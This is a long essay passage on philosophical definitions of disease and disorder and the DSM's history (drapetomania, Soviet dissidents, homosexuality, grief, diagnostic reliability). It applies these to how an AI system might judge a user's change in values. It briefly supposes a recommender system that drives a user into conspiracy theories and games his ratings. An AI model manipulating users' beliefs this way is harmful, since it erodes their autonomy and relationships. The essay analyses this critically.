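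Tristram Engelhardt thought that doctors can't easily separate explaining a person's condition from judging it good or bad. In *The concepts of health and disease*, he argues that these concepts serve both purposes. His best-known example is masturbation, which many nineteenth-century doctors considered a serious disease and blamed for epilepsy, blindness and insanity. Engelhardt argued that their moral disapproval influenced what they took to be medical facts.

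Bill Fulford, a psychiatrist and philosopher, argues that bodily medicine also involves value judgements, but seems factual because people mostly agree on them. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. People mostly agree on what they want from a strawberry, so "a good strawberry" sounds like a description of one that is sweet and free of grubs, whereas "a good picture" sounds like an opinion because people disagree about pictures. For Fulford, a heart attack is like the strawberry, because nearly everyone minds the pain and the danger. Value judgements are easier to notice in psychiatry because it deals with emotions, desires and beliefs, about which people's values differ much more.

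In a 2008 book on the definition of mental disorder, Derek Bolton argues that scientists can't separate the natural part of the mind from what culture has added. Children develop under both influences from birth, so nobody can observe a mind that evolution alone has shaped and compare a patient with it. In his view, people come to clinics because they are distressed or can't do what they need to do, and a definition should start there. Rachel Cooper's 2002 definition also starts with the patient's misfortune. She proposed that a disease is a condition that is bad to have, that makes the person who has it unlucky, and that doctors could in principle treat.

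The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes a view it calls constructivism, which holds that disputes over diagnoses come from conflicts between the values of different groups, not from ignorance of the facts. This seems even more plausible for disputes over changes in values. A father and daughter can agree on every fact about how she lost her faith and still disagree about whether she has grown.

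### Is badness enough?

Boorse distinguishes strong from weak normativism. Strong normativists think that calling a condition unhealthy only expresses disapproval of it, while weak normativists think it also describes the condition. As an example of the strong view, Boorse quotes the psychiatrist Judd Marmor, who said in 1973 that people who attributed homosexuality to disturbed development were merely disapproving of how the development had turned out.

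Boorse's examples count against both views, since shortness can be bad without being a disease, and cowpox is a disease that need not be bad on balance. Normativists may reply that a disease is at least bad other things being equal. Boorse asks in what sense this is true of infertility. If infertility is bad because most people want to be able to have children, medical textbook writers would have to survey people's preferences before listing it as a disease.

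Boorse himself suggests that health resembles intelligence, in that people can describe it without praising it, although they usually value it. But he still gives values a place in medical practice. He reserves "illness" for diseases that are serious and undesirable, and that entitle the patient to special treatment and less blame. Even on his view, then, someone deciding how to respond to a patient needs values. An AI system deciding how to respond to a change in its user is in the same position.

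Counterexamples like his also arise for changes in values. A surgeon might come to care about the victims of a distant war, go there to help, and lose her savings, her marriage and her health as a result. The change would have harmed her badly, but many people would call it growth. A harm test therefore needs to specify which harms count, or allow something else to outweigh them.

### Drapetomania

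In 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed to have discovered a disease, drapetomania, that made enslaved people run away. Critics of normativism often use this example. If a disease is whatever a society disvalues, then drapetomania was a real disease in the South of the 1850s, because white slaveholders disapproved of running away, and it ceased to exist when people's values changed. Almost everyone today wants to say that Cartwright was wrong even in 1851.

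Normativists can say this too, provided they don't also believe that each society is the final authority on what is bad. Boorse notes that psychiatric textbooks often combined normativism with this kind of relativism, but neither requires the other. A normativist who rejects relativism can argue that it was good for enslaved people to escape, that the slaveholders' values were indefensible, and that drapetomania was therefore never a disease. This approach also brings the disagreement into the open, because anyone who calls a desire sick has to say what is bad about it, and others can object.

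Normativists also reply that a factual test would not have stopped Cartwright, because he believed the facts supported his diagnosis. He claimed that black people's blood lacked a vital quality and that they acquired it through hard labour under a white man's control. A doctor who shared his prejudices could have accepted this claim about malfunctioning bodies as a finding of dysfunction.

Both replies have some merit, but neither safeguard is dependable. Open criticism protects people only if they can take part in it, and the people Cartwright diagnosed had no say in Southern medicine. Someone who examines the blood can at least refute a factual claim about it, even if they share the doctor's values. This is a good reason for Wakefield to require both dysfunction and harm. Someone who tries to escape captivity is using ordinary human abilities for an ordinary human purpose, so Cartwright's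 diagnosis would fail Wakefield's factual condition whatever the slaveholders thought of running away.

### Whose standards?

Wakefield's original definition says that a disorder harms a person's well-being "as defined by social values and meanings". *Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions* (Ballesteros and Batalla, 2024) describes how he later clarified that he meant values that have survived deeper argument, rather than people's first reactions or a majority vote. He calls it absurd to think, as some readers took him to mean, that a society's current opinions settle what is harmful. He doesn't appeal to moral truths that hold for every culture either, because he doubts that looking for them is workable, at least for now.

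He also counts only harm that results directly from the dysfunction. If a brain injury leaves a woman with aphasia, a loss of language, her inability to talk to her friends counts because the injury itself causes it. But if a gay man's neighbours shun him, his suffering comes from their prejudice, so his orientation would not be a disorder on this account even if it involved a dysfunction.

Autism is harder to classify in this way because some of the harm depends on how other people behave. Wakefield and his co-authors propose that if others could remove much of a harm with fairly little burden to themselves, it results from their unreasonable failure to adapt. But they think it would be unreasonable to expect everyone to do without spontaneity, emotional cues and unspoken meanings in conversation. So even deciding where a harm comes from depends partly on how much it is fair to ask of other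 people. The same is true of values. If a cattle farmer's daughter becomes a vegetarian and her family quarrels with her at every meal, an observer has to decide who ought to give way before counting the quarrels as harm caused by her new value.

In 2019, Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe proposed a stricter standard, under which a dysfunction is a disease only if it is "properly disvalued", meaning that there is a sound moral justification for regarding it as bad. Wakefield and Conrad (2019) reply in *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?* that Powell and Scarffe have misinterpreted the harm condition, and that it already relies on more objective standards in the culture's system of values, not just on how patients or doctors feel.

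Both standards require some reasoning about values, so they often give the same verdict. They could differ in a society whose settled values are bad. If the slaveholders had examined their values carefully and kept them, a critic using Wakefield's standard would have to show that slavery violated some deeper commitment of their own culture. Under Powell and Scarffe's standard, the critic could say directly that the slaveholders' values were unjustified. The drawback is that someone has to decide which justifications are sound, and in 1851 that could have been a defender of slavery such as Cartwright.

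Cooper prefers to judge harm person by person. She thinks that people who have "symptoms" but suffer no harm should not receive a diagnosis (*Must disorders cause harm?*, 2015). She had argued earlier that schizophrenia is a disease in people for whom it is bad but not in people for whom it is good. Her chapter *On Harm* (2021) challenges Wakefield's reliance on social norms. Some members of the Mad Pride and neurodiversity movements likewise describe themselves as different, not disordered. The simplest version of this standard would let people decide whether a condition harms them, although a condition can be bad for someone who doesn't realise it.

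In *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, Dussault (2021) describes a problem with judging harm this way. What harms people seems to vary much more from person to person than what counts as a disorder. Sterility may be a disaster for a man who wants children and not matter to a monk, yet most doctors would say both men have the same condition.

Amoretti and Lalumera (2019), in *Harm should not be a necessary criterion for mental disorder*, conclude that the general definition should not require harm. They mention Hans Castorp, the hero of Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain*, who on one reading is pleased to have tuberculosis. It would be strange to say that he therefore has no disease, and they think it better to say that the same disease can harm one person and not another. They also argue that "distress" is too vague to use in a definition,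 since it covers everything from mild worry to despair. They add that people who hoard possessions may report little distress while their homes become unusable.

Bodily medicine supports them, because doctors diagnose early cancers that cause neither pain nor disability. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, adds the example of emphysema, a lung disease. By pathologists' standards, as many as half the population may have it, mostly without symptoms, but a survey found that health professionals had diagnosed it in only 18 people per 1,000.

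These examples show one way a harm test could fail an AI system. After his first evening of conspiracy videos, Bob has lost only sleep. If the system waits for clear harm, it may continue for months, until he has quarrelled with his family and no longer wants to stop. But dropping the harm requirement isn't an option here, because the definition would then depend entirely on dysfunction, and Bob probably has none.

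Amoretti and Lalumera also ask whose harm counts. Depression harms the patient, whereas the criteria for antisocial personality disorder seem to concern harm to other people. According to Greenberg (2025), Cooper thinks that we shouldn't speak of disorder when people cause harm without suffering any. That limit is sensible in psychiatry, but we can't use it in a test for value corruption. If a man comes to enjoy humiliating his colleagues and prospers as a result, counting only harm to him would make the change look like growth. The change has damaged his values, and we need a moral standard to recognise that.

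### A harmful condition with moral value

Jean Améry, an Austrian-born writer, survived torture and Auschwitz. Twenty years later he still couldn't trust the world or look forward to the future. Doctors often diagnosed such survivors with "KZ-Syndrom", or concentration camp syndrome, but Améry rejected the label. In a 1966 essay, he defended his resentment as a moral stance. West Germany had grown prosperous, and people were urging victims to forgive and move on. Améry held on to his resentment so that the perpetrators would have to face what they had done.

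Ballesteros and Batalla argue that a condition like Améry's could satisfy both parts of Wakefield's definition. Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz accept that prolonged distress after a trauma can be normal, but they expect a healthy person to adapt eventually, and Améry could not and would not. He called his own sense of time disordered. The harm is also clear, since he felt alone among other people, and society could not reasonably remove that harm by living permanently in the past with him. Ballesteros and Batalla conclude that the definition would wrongly classify such a condition as a disorder, and they want it to take into account whether the condition has moral value and whether it belongs to the most meaningful life open to that person.

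Defenders of Wakefield might say that Améry had a disorder but was free to refuse treatment. Ballesteros and Batalla answer that a diagnosis would prevent people from recognising that he might be morally right. This seems too strong, because a person can have both nightmares that need treatment and a justified grievance. Ballesteros and Batalla also admit that nobody knows whether he had a dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. The example is more convincing as an argument about values. An assistant designed to improve its users' well-being might have encouraged Améry to let go of his resentment and counted each step towards forgiveness as progress, even though by his own standards it would have been helping the perpetrators to forget.

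### Drawing the line openly

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in *You Don't Want A Purely Biological, Apolitical Taxonomy Of Mental Disorders* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that people who ask for a value-free classification wouldn't like the result. They want it to exclude conditions that don't deserve stigma and include those for which patients deserve treatment. A purely biological classification might not do that. For example, panic attacks and blissful states in meditation might involve similar feedback in the brain, but only panic should count as a disorder.

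Alexander's most contentious example compares homosexuality with paedophilia. He speculates, on what he admits is little evidence, that the two may have similar biological causes. For him, the difference that matters is moral, because gay adults choose partners who can consent and whom they don't harm, whereas children can't consent and abuse harms them. If the biology turned out to be similar, a purely biological classification would have to treat the two alike, so he would rather state the moral reason for separating them.

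The economist Bryan Caplan took this as support for his view that mental illnesses are merely unusual preferences. For Caplan, a disease is a constraint that a person couldn't overcome even with a gun to their head. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander replies that someone with a migraine could go to a loud party at gunpoint, but this doesn't make a migraine a preference for dark rooms. He also argues that preferences and constraints differ in degree. People who hold their breath feel at each moment that they could manage another second, yet no reward would get most of them to three minutes.

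An ordinary wish for pizza and the hunger of Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition, lie on the same scale. Some people with the syndrome have broken locks to get at food, and one 17-year-old died after overeating at a family party. Alexander calls the first a preference and the second a disease based on how easily the person can satisfy the desire, whether they are content to have it, whether others find it normal, and how much trouble it causes. An assistant could ask a user about all of these. But Alexander gives no rule for weighing them against each other, and judging by what others find normal would have counted against the gay man in 1965.

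Alexander accepts that even "is cancer a disease?" is in a sense a political question, but people don't argue about it because nobody wants to cough up blood. People rarely agree so completely about a change in values, because most new values have supporters, including the person who has just acquired them.

### When the standard changes too

A person who breaks a leg usually thinks it is bad both before and after the accident. Someone whose values change may judge the change differently afterwards, because the values they judge it by have changed. The gay man now sees his contentment as a relief, but when he wanted to be straight he might have seen it as giving up. Bob thinks he has finally woken up, though he would once have been horrified by his new outlook.

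An AI system that sides with the earlier self has to treat both changes as harmful, while one that sides with the later self has to approve of both. An outside judge can tell the two changes apart, but only by bringing in a third set of values, and many of the judges available in 1965 would have condemned the gay man.

The later self's standard is also the easiest for a system to game, as Bob's ratings showed. A recommender system with hundreds of millions of users can also gradually change social norms, which may seem a safer standard because Bob doesn't control them.

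A partial solution is to judge the change by values the person held throughout. Bob presumably always wanted to believe what is true, and may always have wanted to stay close to his family. If the conspiracy theories are false and have driven his family away, both versions of Bob have a reason to regret them. This works less well when the new value takes priority over the old ones. The woman with anorexia may still care about her friends and her studies, but she now ranks thinness above them, and she and her doctors disagree about that ranking.

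### How people sort good changes from bad

Many people would say they can tell without a theory when someone has become a better person or is "no longer themselves". Psychologists and philosophers have tested what these judgments depend on. Much of this work starts from the case of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an 1848 explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. According to his doctor, Gage became so rude and unreliable that his friends said he was no longer Gage.

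Kevin Tobia noticed that Phineas Gage's story involves both a large change and a change for the worse. In an experiment published in 2015, he separated the two by giving people different versions of the story. In one, a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man became kind. The two men changed by the same amount, but participants were more inclined to deny that the survivor was the same person when he had become cruel. Tobia called this the Phineas Gage effect.

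George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three studies in 2014. In the first, people read about characters whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour reflected the character's "true self", the person they really were deep down. They were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better. The second study compared liberals and conservatives, using some changes that the two groups would evaluate differently. Each group tended to find the true self in the behaviour it approved of. The third study tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with considered beliefs. People still tended to see the true self in good behaviour, whether that behaviour came from a belief or a feeling.

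In a 2015 study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols looked for a similar pattern in real life by questioning 248 family members of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and social behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person. Across the sample, changes in moral character predicted this feeling best, whereas memory loss had little measurable effect. The study recorded only relatives' impressions, and because all the patients had been getting worse, it can't show how families respond to moral improvement.

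None of the three teams asked people to label changes as growth or corruption. But their results suggest that an AI system trained to predict such labels would learn partly which values its raters liked. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters are secular and 30 are devout, and that each labels changes according to their own values. A woman who leaves a strict church would get 70 votes for growth, and a woman who joins one would get 30. With 70 devout and 30 secular raters, the two counts would be reversed. Real raters would be less predictable, but their values would still influence the labels the system learned from.

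This would also be hard to notice, because raters may sincerely believe they are perceiving something about the person. A system trained on their labels could tell a user who had become more religious, or less, that the change wasn't really them. It might also fail to object when a manipulator produced values that the raters admired. A developer could check for this by showing raters the same story with only the direction of change reversed. If the label changes too, the raters are judging the person's new values and not how the person came to hold them.

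A normativist can accept these results. If growth means change for the better, people should consult their values when they identify it, and the experiments can't show that those values are wrong. But the experiments do undermine the idea that a developer could avoid choosing a moral standard by asking ordinary people to identify growth.

### The six cases under four standards

The table applies four standards of harm to the six cases. The last column uses moral views that most readers today would probably defend.

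| Case | Norms around the person | The person's earlier values | The person's later values | Justified moral standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Harmless | Harmless | Good | Harmless |
| Elsa | Good in the cult, harmless outside | Harmless | Good | Harmless, though the cult wronged her |
| Medicated gambler | Harmful | Harmful | Unclear | Harmful |
| Woman with anorexia | Harmful | Probably harmful | Good | Harmful |
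| Gay man in 1965 | Harmful | Harmful | Good | Good |
| Bob | Depends on his circle | Harmful | Good | Harmful |

The harm test fails most clearly in Elsa's case. Loving jazz does her no harm by any of these standards, so a test of the new value alone cannot distinguish her from Daniel. The cult did harm her with its drugs and coercion, but that harm lies in how she came to love jazz.

The gambler is easier to judge by harm than by dysfunction, because an observer doesn't need to know about his medicine. His debts are bad by almost any standard, and he may agree. But an observer who looks only at harm can't distinguish him from someone who gambles away his savings without ever taking a dopamine agonist, and the two may need different help.

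The gay man's result in the first column is based on social norms as most people would have stated them in 1965. Wakefield could argue that deeper American commitments, such as liberty and privacy, already supported the man, and some people argued this at the time. But an AI system that learned its standards from what most people then wrote and said would probably have learned their prejudice.

Only the last column gives the expected answer for both the surgeon and Bob, and for Bob that answer depends on more than his losses. If his theories were true, he might have quarrelled and lost friends because he saw something that others refused to see, much as the surgeon's losses came from helping. So someone has to find out whether Bob's beliefs are true before an observer can count his losses as evidence of corruption.

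## How the DSM has drawn and redrawn the line

Editors of a diagnostic manual have to decide whether to include a borderline condition, while philosophers can leave the question open. The American Psychiatric Association has made these decisions since it published the first DSM in 1952, and it has reversed some. The first two editions had no general definition of mental disorder. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the work on the third edition, added one in 1980, and later committees kept its outline but changed the wording.

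### The definition, clause by clause

*Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares all six versions. Two repeat the previous text, and the 1987 and 1994 versions differ by only a few words, so three columns are enough to show what changed.

| Clause | DSM-III (1980) | DSM-III-R (1987) and DSM-IV (1994) | DSM-5 (2013) and DSM-5-TR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
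| Distress or disability | Typically present | Present, or else a much higher risk of death, pain, disability or an important loss of freedom | Usually present |
| Dysfunction | Clinicians infer one | The condition must be a manifestation of one in the person | The condition reflects one in the processes underlying mental functioning |
| Expectable responses | No exclusion | Not a disorder if merely expectable (DSM-IV: and culturally sanctioned) | Not a disorder if expectable or culturally approved |
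| Deviance and conflict with society | Conflict with society alone is not a disorder | Not a disorder unless a symptom of dysfunction in the person | Not a disorder unless it results from dysfunction in the person |

The DSM's definition of mental disorder has gradually shifted its emphasis from distress to dysfunction. The 1980 definition began with distress or disability and treated dysfunction as something clinicians inferred. In DSM-5, dysfunction comes first, and disorders are only "usually" associated with distress or disability, so neither is required. Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves (2018), in *Mental Disorder*, call this a major change that hardly anyone discussed. They prefer the older emphasis because they think moral and religious views influence judgements of dysfunction more than judgements of distress. Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021), in *What is a mental disorder?*, concede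 that "usually" may be technically accurate, but Stein and Kendler had helped to write a proposed definition that left the word out.

The change matters less in the clinic, because the criteria for many individual diagnoses still require significant distress or impairment. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Use of the Manual* (2022), the manual uses this threshold because, without clear biological markers, nobody has been able to separate normal from pathological symptoms completely.

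A smaller change in DSM-5 replaced an "and" with an "or". Under DSM-IV, a reaction to a loss had to be both expectable and culturally sanctioned to not count as a disorder. Under DSM-5 either is enough, so a mourner's open weeping is not a disorder if it is expectable, even if their community disapproves of it.

None of the six versions explains what a dysfunction is. Kinghorn (2013), in *The Biopolitics of Defining "Mental Disorder"*, argues that this omission makes the definition circular for most diagnoses. Clinicians infer from a patient's distress or inability to cope that something inside the patient has failed. If a critic asks why the trouble is a disorder and not a conflict with society, the answer is that same inferred failure. Alzheimer's disease is an exception, because pathologists can find damage in the brain without relying on the patient's distress or ability to cope.

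Kinghorn also shows that the definition had little influence on the manual. Spitzer's team wrote the 1980 version in the last months of the project, after making the main decisions, and Kinghorn found no evidence that later committees used the definition to decide what to include. He thinks its real purpose was to reassure critics that psychiatrists had a legitimate field of their own, and he would drop it from the manual. The committees' disputes over particular conditions are therefore a better guide to how they worked than the definition is.

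### Dissidents and the deviance clause

From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists confined many political dissidents in hospitals. A common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", a category that the Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky developed. He believed that schizophrenia could progress so slowly that a patient might go years without hallucinations and seem only stubborn, suspicious or preoccupied with reforming society.

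Petro Grigorenko was a Soviet general who criticised the Communist Party leadership and later campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, a people whom Stalin had deported. After his arrest in 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second commission diagnosed a paranoid development of the personality and treated his persistent ideas about reform as part of the illness. He remained in psychiatric hospitals until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness.

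Most of the DSM's clauses would not have helped him. His protests ended his career, which could count as disability, and put him at risk of "an important loss of freedom". That risk satisfies the 1987 definition even though the state created it. Few Soviet generals protested, so his behaviour was hardly an expectable response. That leaves the clause on deviance, which since 1987 has mentioned political, religious and sexual behaviour. But it makes an exception for deviance that comes from a dysfunction, and the Serbsky commission claimed to have found a dysfunction in him.

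The clause requires evidence of illness beyond the dissent, so it would still have had some value if someone could have enforced it. The psychiatrists in Tashkent looked for such evidence and found none. But no wording could have protected Grigorenko, because the security police chose the second commission.

The American psychiatrist Walter Reich, who studied the Soviet doctors, concluded that many of them sincerely saw illness in dissidents. They had learned a very broad concept of schizophrenia, and open dissent was so dangerous that it looked irrational to them. A 1973 World Health Organization study of nine centres also found that psychiatrists in Moscow used the diagnosis more broadly than those in most other places. A clinician who sincerely applies a bad category can therefore do much the same harm as one who lies, and is less likely to notice it.

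### Homosexuality

The first DSM, published in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". Kinghorn notes that it described people in this group as ill primarily in terms of society and conformity with their culture. Conflict with society was then an accepted ground for diagnosis, though later editions excluded it. In 1968, DSM-II moved homosexuality to the "sexual deviations".

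According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), the psychiatrists of the time were so confident because they based their theories mainly on patients who had come for treatment, and some researchers studied prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Alfred Kinsey's surveys had already suggested that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed. American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research.

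Protests made the American Psychiatric Association examine its classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder. Gay and lesbian activists disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and organisers then invited some of the activists to speak. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer addressed the meeting in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous", because a doctor known to be gay could lose his career.

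Spitzer set out the case for change in a paper that became part of the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). He compared the other conditions in DSM-II and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or were associated with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself met neither criterion.

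Spitzer's opponents could answer that being unable to function heterosexually was itself an impairment. He replied that if falling short of some ideal of functioning were enough for a diagnosis, the manual would also have to list celibacy, revolutionary behaviour, religious fanaticism, racism, vegetarianism and male chauvinism. This is a strong argument against diagnosing people for failing to meet an ideal. It also implies that a bad value, such as racism, need not be a disorder.

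He wrote that removing the diagnosis did not mean that homosexuality was "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality, and that psychiatrists didn't have to agree on its causes. Both sides could therefore accept the change without giving up their theories. He also asserted that modern treatments enabled a significant proportion of gay people who wanted to change their orientation to do so. Drescher points out that nobody had properly verified the psychoanalysts' claims of cures. The argument for removal didn't depend on whether such treatments worked.

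The trustees approved the change in December 1973, with 13 votes in favour, two abstentions and four members absent, according to Time magazine. The psychoanalyst Charles Socarides, who called it "the medical hoax of the century", circulated a petition for a referendum of the whole membership. The American Psychiatric Association Foundation gives the result as 5,854 votes for the trustees' position and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. The trustees won 58% of ballots, including abstentions, but only about a third of the 17,910 eligible members voted for their position. Eight psychiatrists demanded a new vote, objecting that a gay rights organisation had conceived and paid for a letter in which the association's leaders urged members to support the trustees (Kihss, 1974, *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, New York Times).

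Opponents have often said since then that science can't be decided by a vote. Drescher replies that the opponents asked for the vote, and that members voted on whether to support the trustees' decision and the process behind it. The 10,000 ballots settled the association's policy, but they were no evidence about gay people's mental health, whereas Hooker's study of 60 men was.

The change was also incomplete, because the trustees replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for gay people who were troubled by their orientation or wished to change it. In 1980, DSM-III renamed the diagnosis "ego-dystonic homosexuality" ("ego-dystonic" means experienced as alien and unwanted). Its criteria required patients to say that their homosexual arousal was unwanted and a persistent source of distress.

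This made the diagnosis depend on the patient's attitude to the orientation. If two men had the same desires and equally successful lives, but only one wished he were straight, only he would have a disorder. A therapist could relieve it by changing his orientation, if that were possible, or by helping him to stop minding it. Critics asked whether black people unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were also mentally ill.

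The association dropped the category in 1987, but distress about one's sexual orientation remained an example under a residual diagnosis until DSM-5 appeared in 2013. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* recounts that the World Health Organization included an ego-dystonic category in the classification it approved in 1990, three years after the association had dropped its own. The next edition, which took effect in 2022, omitted it.

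Spitzer came to think that the facts could not settle the dispute. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), he argued that it was about a value judgement on heterosexuality. A gay man with a happy sex life is impaired if the standard is heterosexual functioning but not if it is sexual functioning in general, so the committee had to choose a standard before it could apply the clause.

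### Grief

Someone whose husband has just died may sleep badly, lose weight, cry every day and take no interest in anything. These are also symptoms of major depression, which a clinician can diagnose after two weeks. DSM-III introduced a bereavement exclusion to avoid treating ordinary mourning as an illness. Under DSM-IV, clinicians were not to diagnose depression in the first two months after a death unless the person had more serious signs, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or a morbid sense of worthlessness.

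DSM-5 removed the bereavement exclusion in 2013. Supporters, including the psychiatrists Kenneth Kendler and Sidney Zisook, argued that depression after a death closely resembles depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, for which the manual had no exclusion. They also argued that the exclusion might keep some bereaved people from treatment they needed. Critics, including Allen Frances, who had chaired the work on DSM-IV, feared that doctors would prescribe antidepressants for normal sorrow.

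Wakefield and his co-authors had already examined the same resemblance in a 2007 study of survey data and drawn the opposite conclusion. They argued that if uncomplicated reactions to a death and to a divorce are alike, and the first is not a disorder, then the exclusion should cover both. Both sides accepted that the reactions were similar, but the similarity couldn't settle their disagreement about whether it was worse to diagnose a healthy mourner or to miss a sick one.

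DSM-5 is slightly inconsistent about grief. In its criteria for depression, it replaced the bereavement exclusion with a note that leaves the decision to clinical judgement, based on the person's history and culture. But under its general definition of mental disorder, an expectable response to the death of a loved one is not a disorder.

In 2022, DSM-5-TR added prolonged grief disorder. An adult can receive the diagnosis only if the death happened at least twelve months ago. The mourner must still long for the dead person intensely or be preoccupied with them nearly every day, and must have at least three further symptoms, such as emotional numbness or a feeling that life has no meaning. The grief must also cause significant distress or impairment and clearly exceed the norms of the person's culture. The World Health Organization's classification sets the threshold for a similar diagnosis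 at six months, so a widower nine months after his wife's death could have a disorder under that system but not under DSM-5-TR.

In *The Future DSM* (2026), an article for Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab writes that the committee reportedly set this threshold at a longer period than the research supported because it feared a public backlash. He compares this with Spitzer's explanation that depression requires five symptoms because four seemed too few and six too many. Aftab doesn't object to starting with a best guess, but he wants the manual to disclose the evidence behind each threshold and how another choice would serve different clinical goals. For example, a year's wait protects more people from an unnecessary diagnosis but delays help for some people who can't recover on their own.

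### Whether clinicians agree

A definition is of little practical use if two clinicians apply it differently to the same patient. The DSM-5 committee tested this in field trials at medical centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, at most about two weeks apart, and made their diagnoses without knowing what the other had decided. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

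kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. If they did so at random, they would agree on about 58 patients (9 whom both diagnosed and 49 whom neither did). If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Even with agreement on 70 patients, the second clinician diagnosed depression in only 15 of the 30 whom the first diagnosed.

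That is close to the real result for depression. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported these figures, among others, in 2013:

| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mostly dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

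The researchers called values from 0.6 to 0.79 very good, from 0.4 to 0.59 good, and from 0.2 to 0.39 questionable. Critics thought these labels too generous, since many statisticians call anything below 0.4 poor. The researchers replied that earlier studies had achieved higher figures with carefully selected patients or specially trained interviewers, whereas their clinicians had worked much as they normally would. Both points seem fair. The trials give a realistic picture of practice, and they show that two clinicians often disagree about the most familiar diagnoses in psychiatry.

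Agreement doesn't show that a diagnosis is right, however. Homosexuality, which the manual listed as a disorder in 1965, may have been one of its most reliable diagnoses, because two psychiatrists who each asked a man whether he was attracted to men would almost always have reached the same diagnosis. By contrast, nobody has established that people can agree on what counts as value corruption, even when they know the facts of the case. A developer who wants to use such a category should first run this kind of trial with raters of different outlooks, and should treat high agreement as only a minimum requirement.

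### The six cases under the current definition

Daniel is easy. He is neither distressed nor disabled, and nothing about his new love of jazz suggests a dysfunction.

DSM-5 comes close to describing Elsa. Its dissociative disorders include changes in identity after prolonged and intense coercive persuasion, and it gives recruitment by a cult as one example. But this diagnosis also requires significant distress or impairment. If Elsa is happy and copes well, she has no disorder, even though her change came about in the way the entry describes.

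The medicated gambler fits the general definition, because he has lost money and a drug is disturbing his brain. But according to the DSM-5 text, clinicians should not make the specific diagnosis of gambling disorder if the urge goes away when the patient reduces or stops a dopamine drug.

The woman with anorexia has a disorder under every version, even if she feels no distress. The 1987 wording fits her particularly well because it mentions an increased risk of death. DSM-5 dropped that phrase, but she still qualifies because starvation is disabling and the criteria for anorexia don't require her to mind being thin.

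Whether the gay man has a disorder under the DSM depends on the date, even if his feelings and conduct are identical throughout. In 1965 the DSM listed his orientation as a disorder, whether or not he was content with it. Under the 1973 category, he had a disorder only while he wished to be straight. Since 2013, neither being content with his orientation nor wishing to change it has counted as a disorder in itself.

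By the DSM's criteria, Bob has no disorder. The deviance clause protects unusual political beliefs, and a belief is not a delusion if other members of the person's subculture ordinarily accept it. Bob's recommender system has given him such a subculture. An AI system that used this rule would find nothing wrong with what the recommender did.

### The next manual

In January 2026 the association published a plan for the manual's future. As the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) sets out, an assessment would have four parts, or domains:

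- the patient's circumstances, including poverty, culture, stage of life, daily functioning and quality of life;
- biological factors, including any biomarkers (measurable signs of a condition, such as a blood test result);
- diagnoses, which could be broad or specific depending on what the clinician knows;
- features that occur across many diagnoses, such as anxiety.

The biological domain will contain little at first. Aftab quotes the committee's finding that, apart from recent progress on Alzheimer's disease, no biomarker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. This should discourage anyone who hopes a brain scan will soon distinguish corruption from growth, since psychiatrists can't yet use one to diagnose schizophrenia.

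A proposal that is more useful for thinking about values would make functioning and quality of life essential parts of a diagnosis and assess them separately. Functioning covers what a person can do, such as going to work and keeping up friendships. Quality of life is the person's own view of their life, given what they care about. Two people with the same impairment may rate their lives very differently. After a change of values, the two measures can move in opposite directions, which a single score for well-being would hide. A recent convert may be happier but see fewer friends, while someone who leaves a strict sect may be lonely for a year but able to do more than before.

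The committee also wants to replace occasional new editions with an online manual that it can revise continuously, and to involve as experts people who have lived with mental disorders. It has not announced a date for the next edition, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026).

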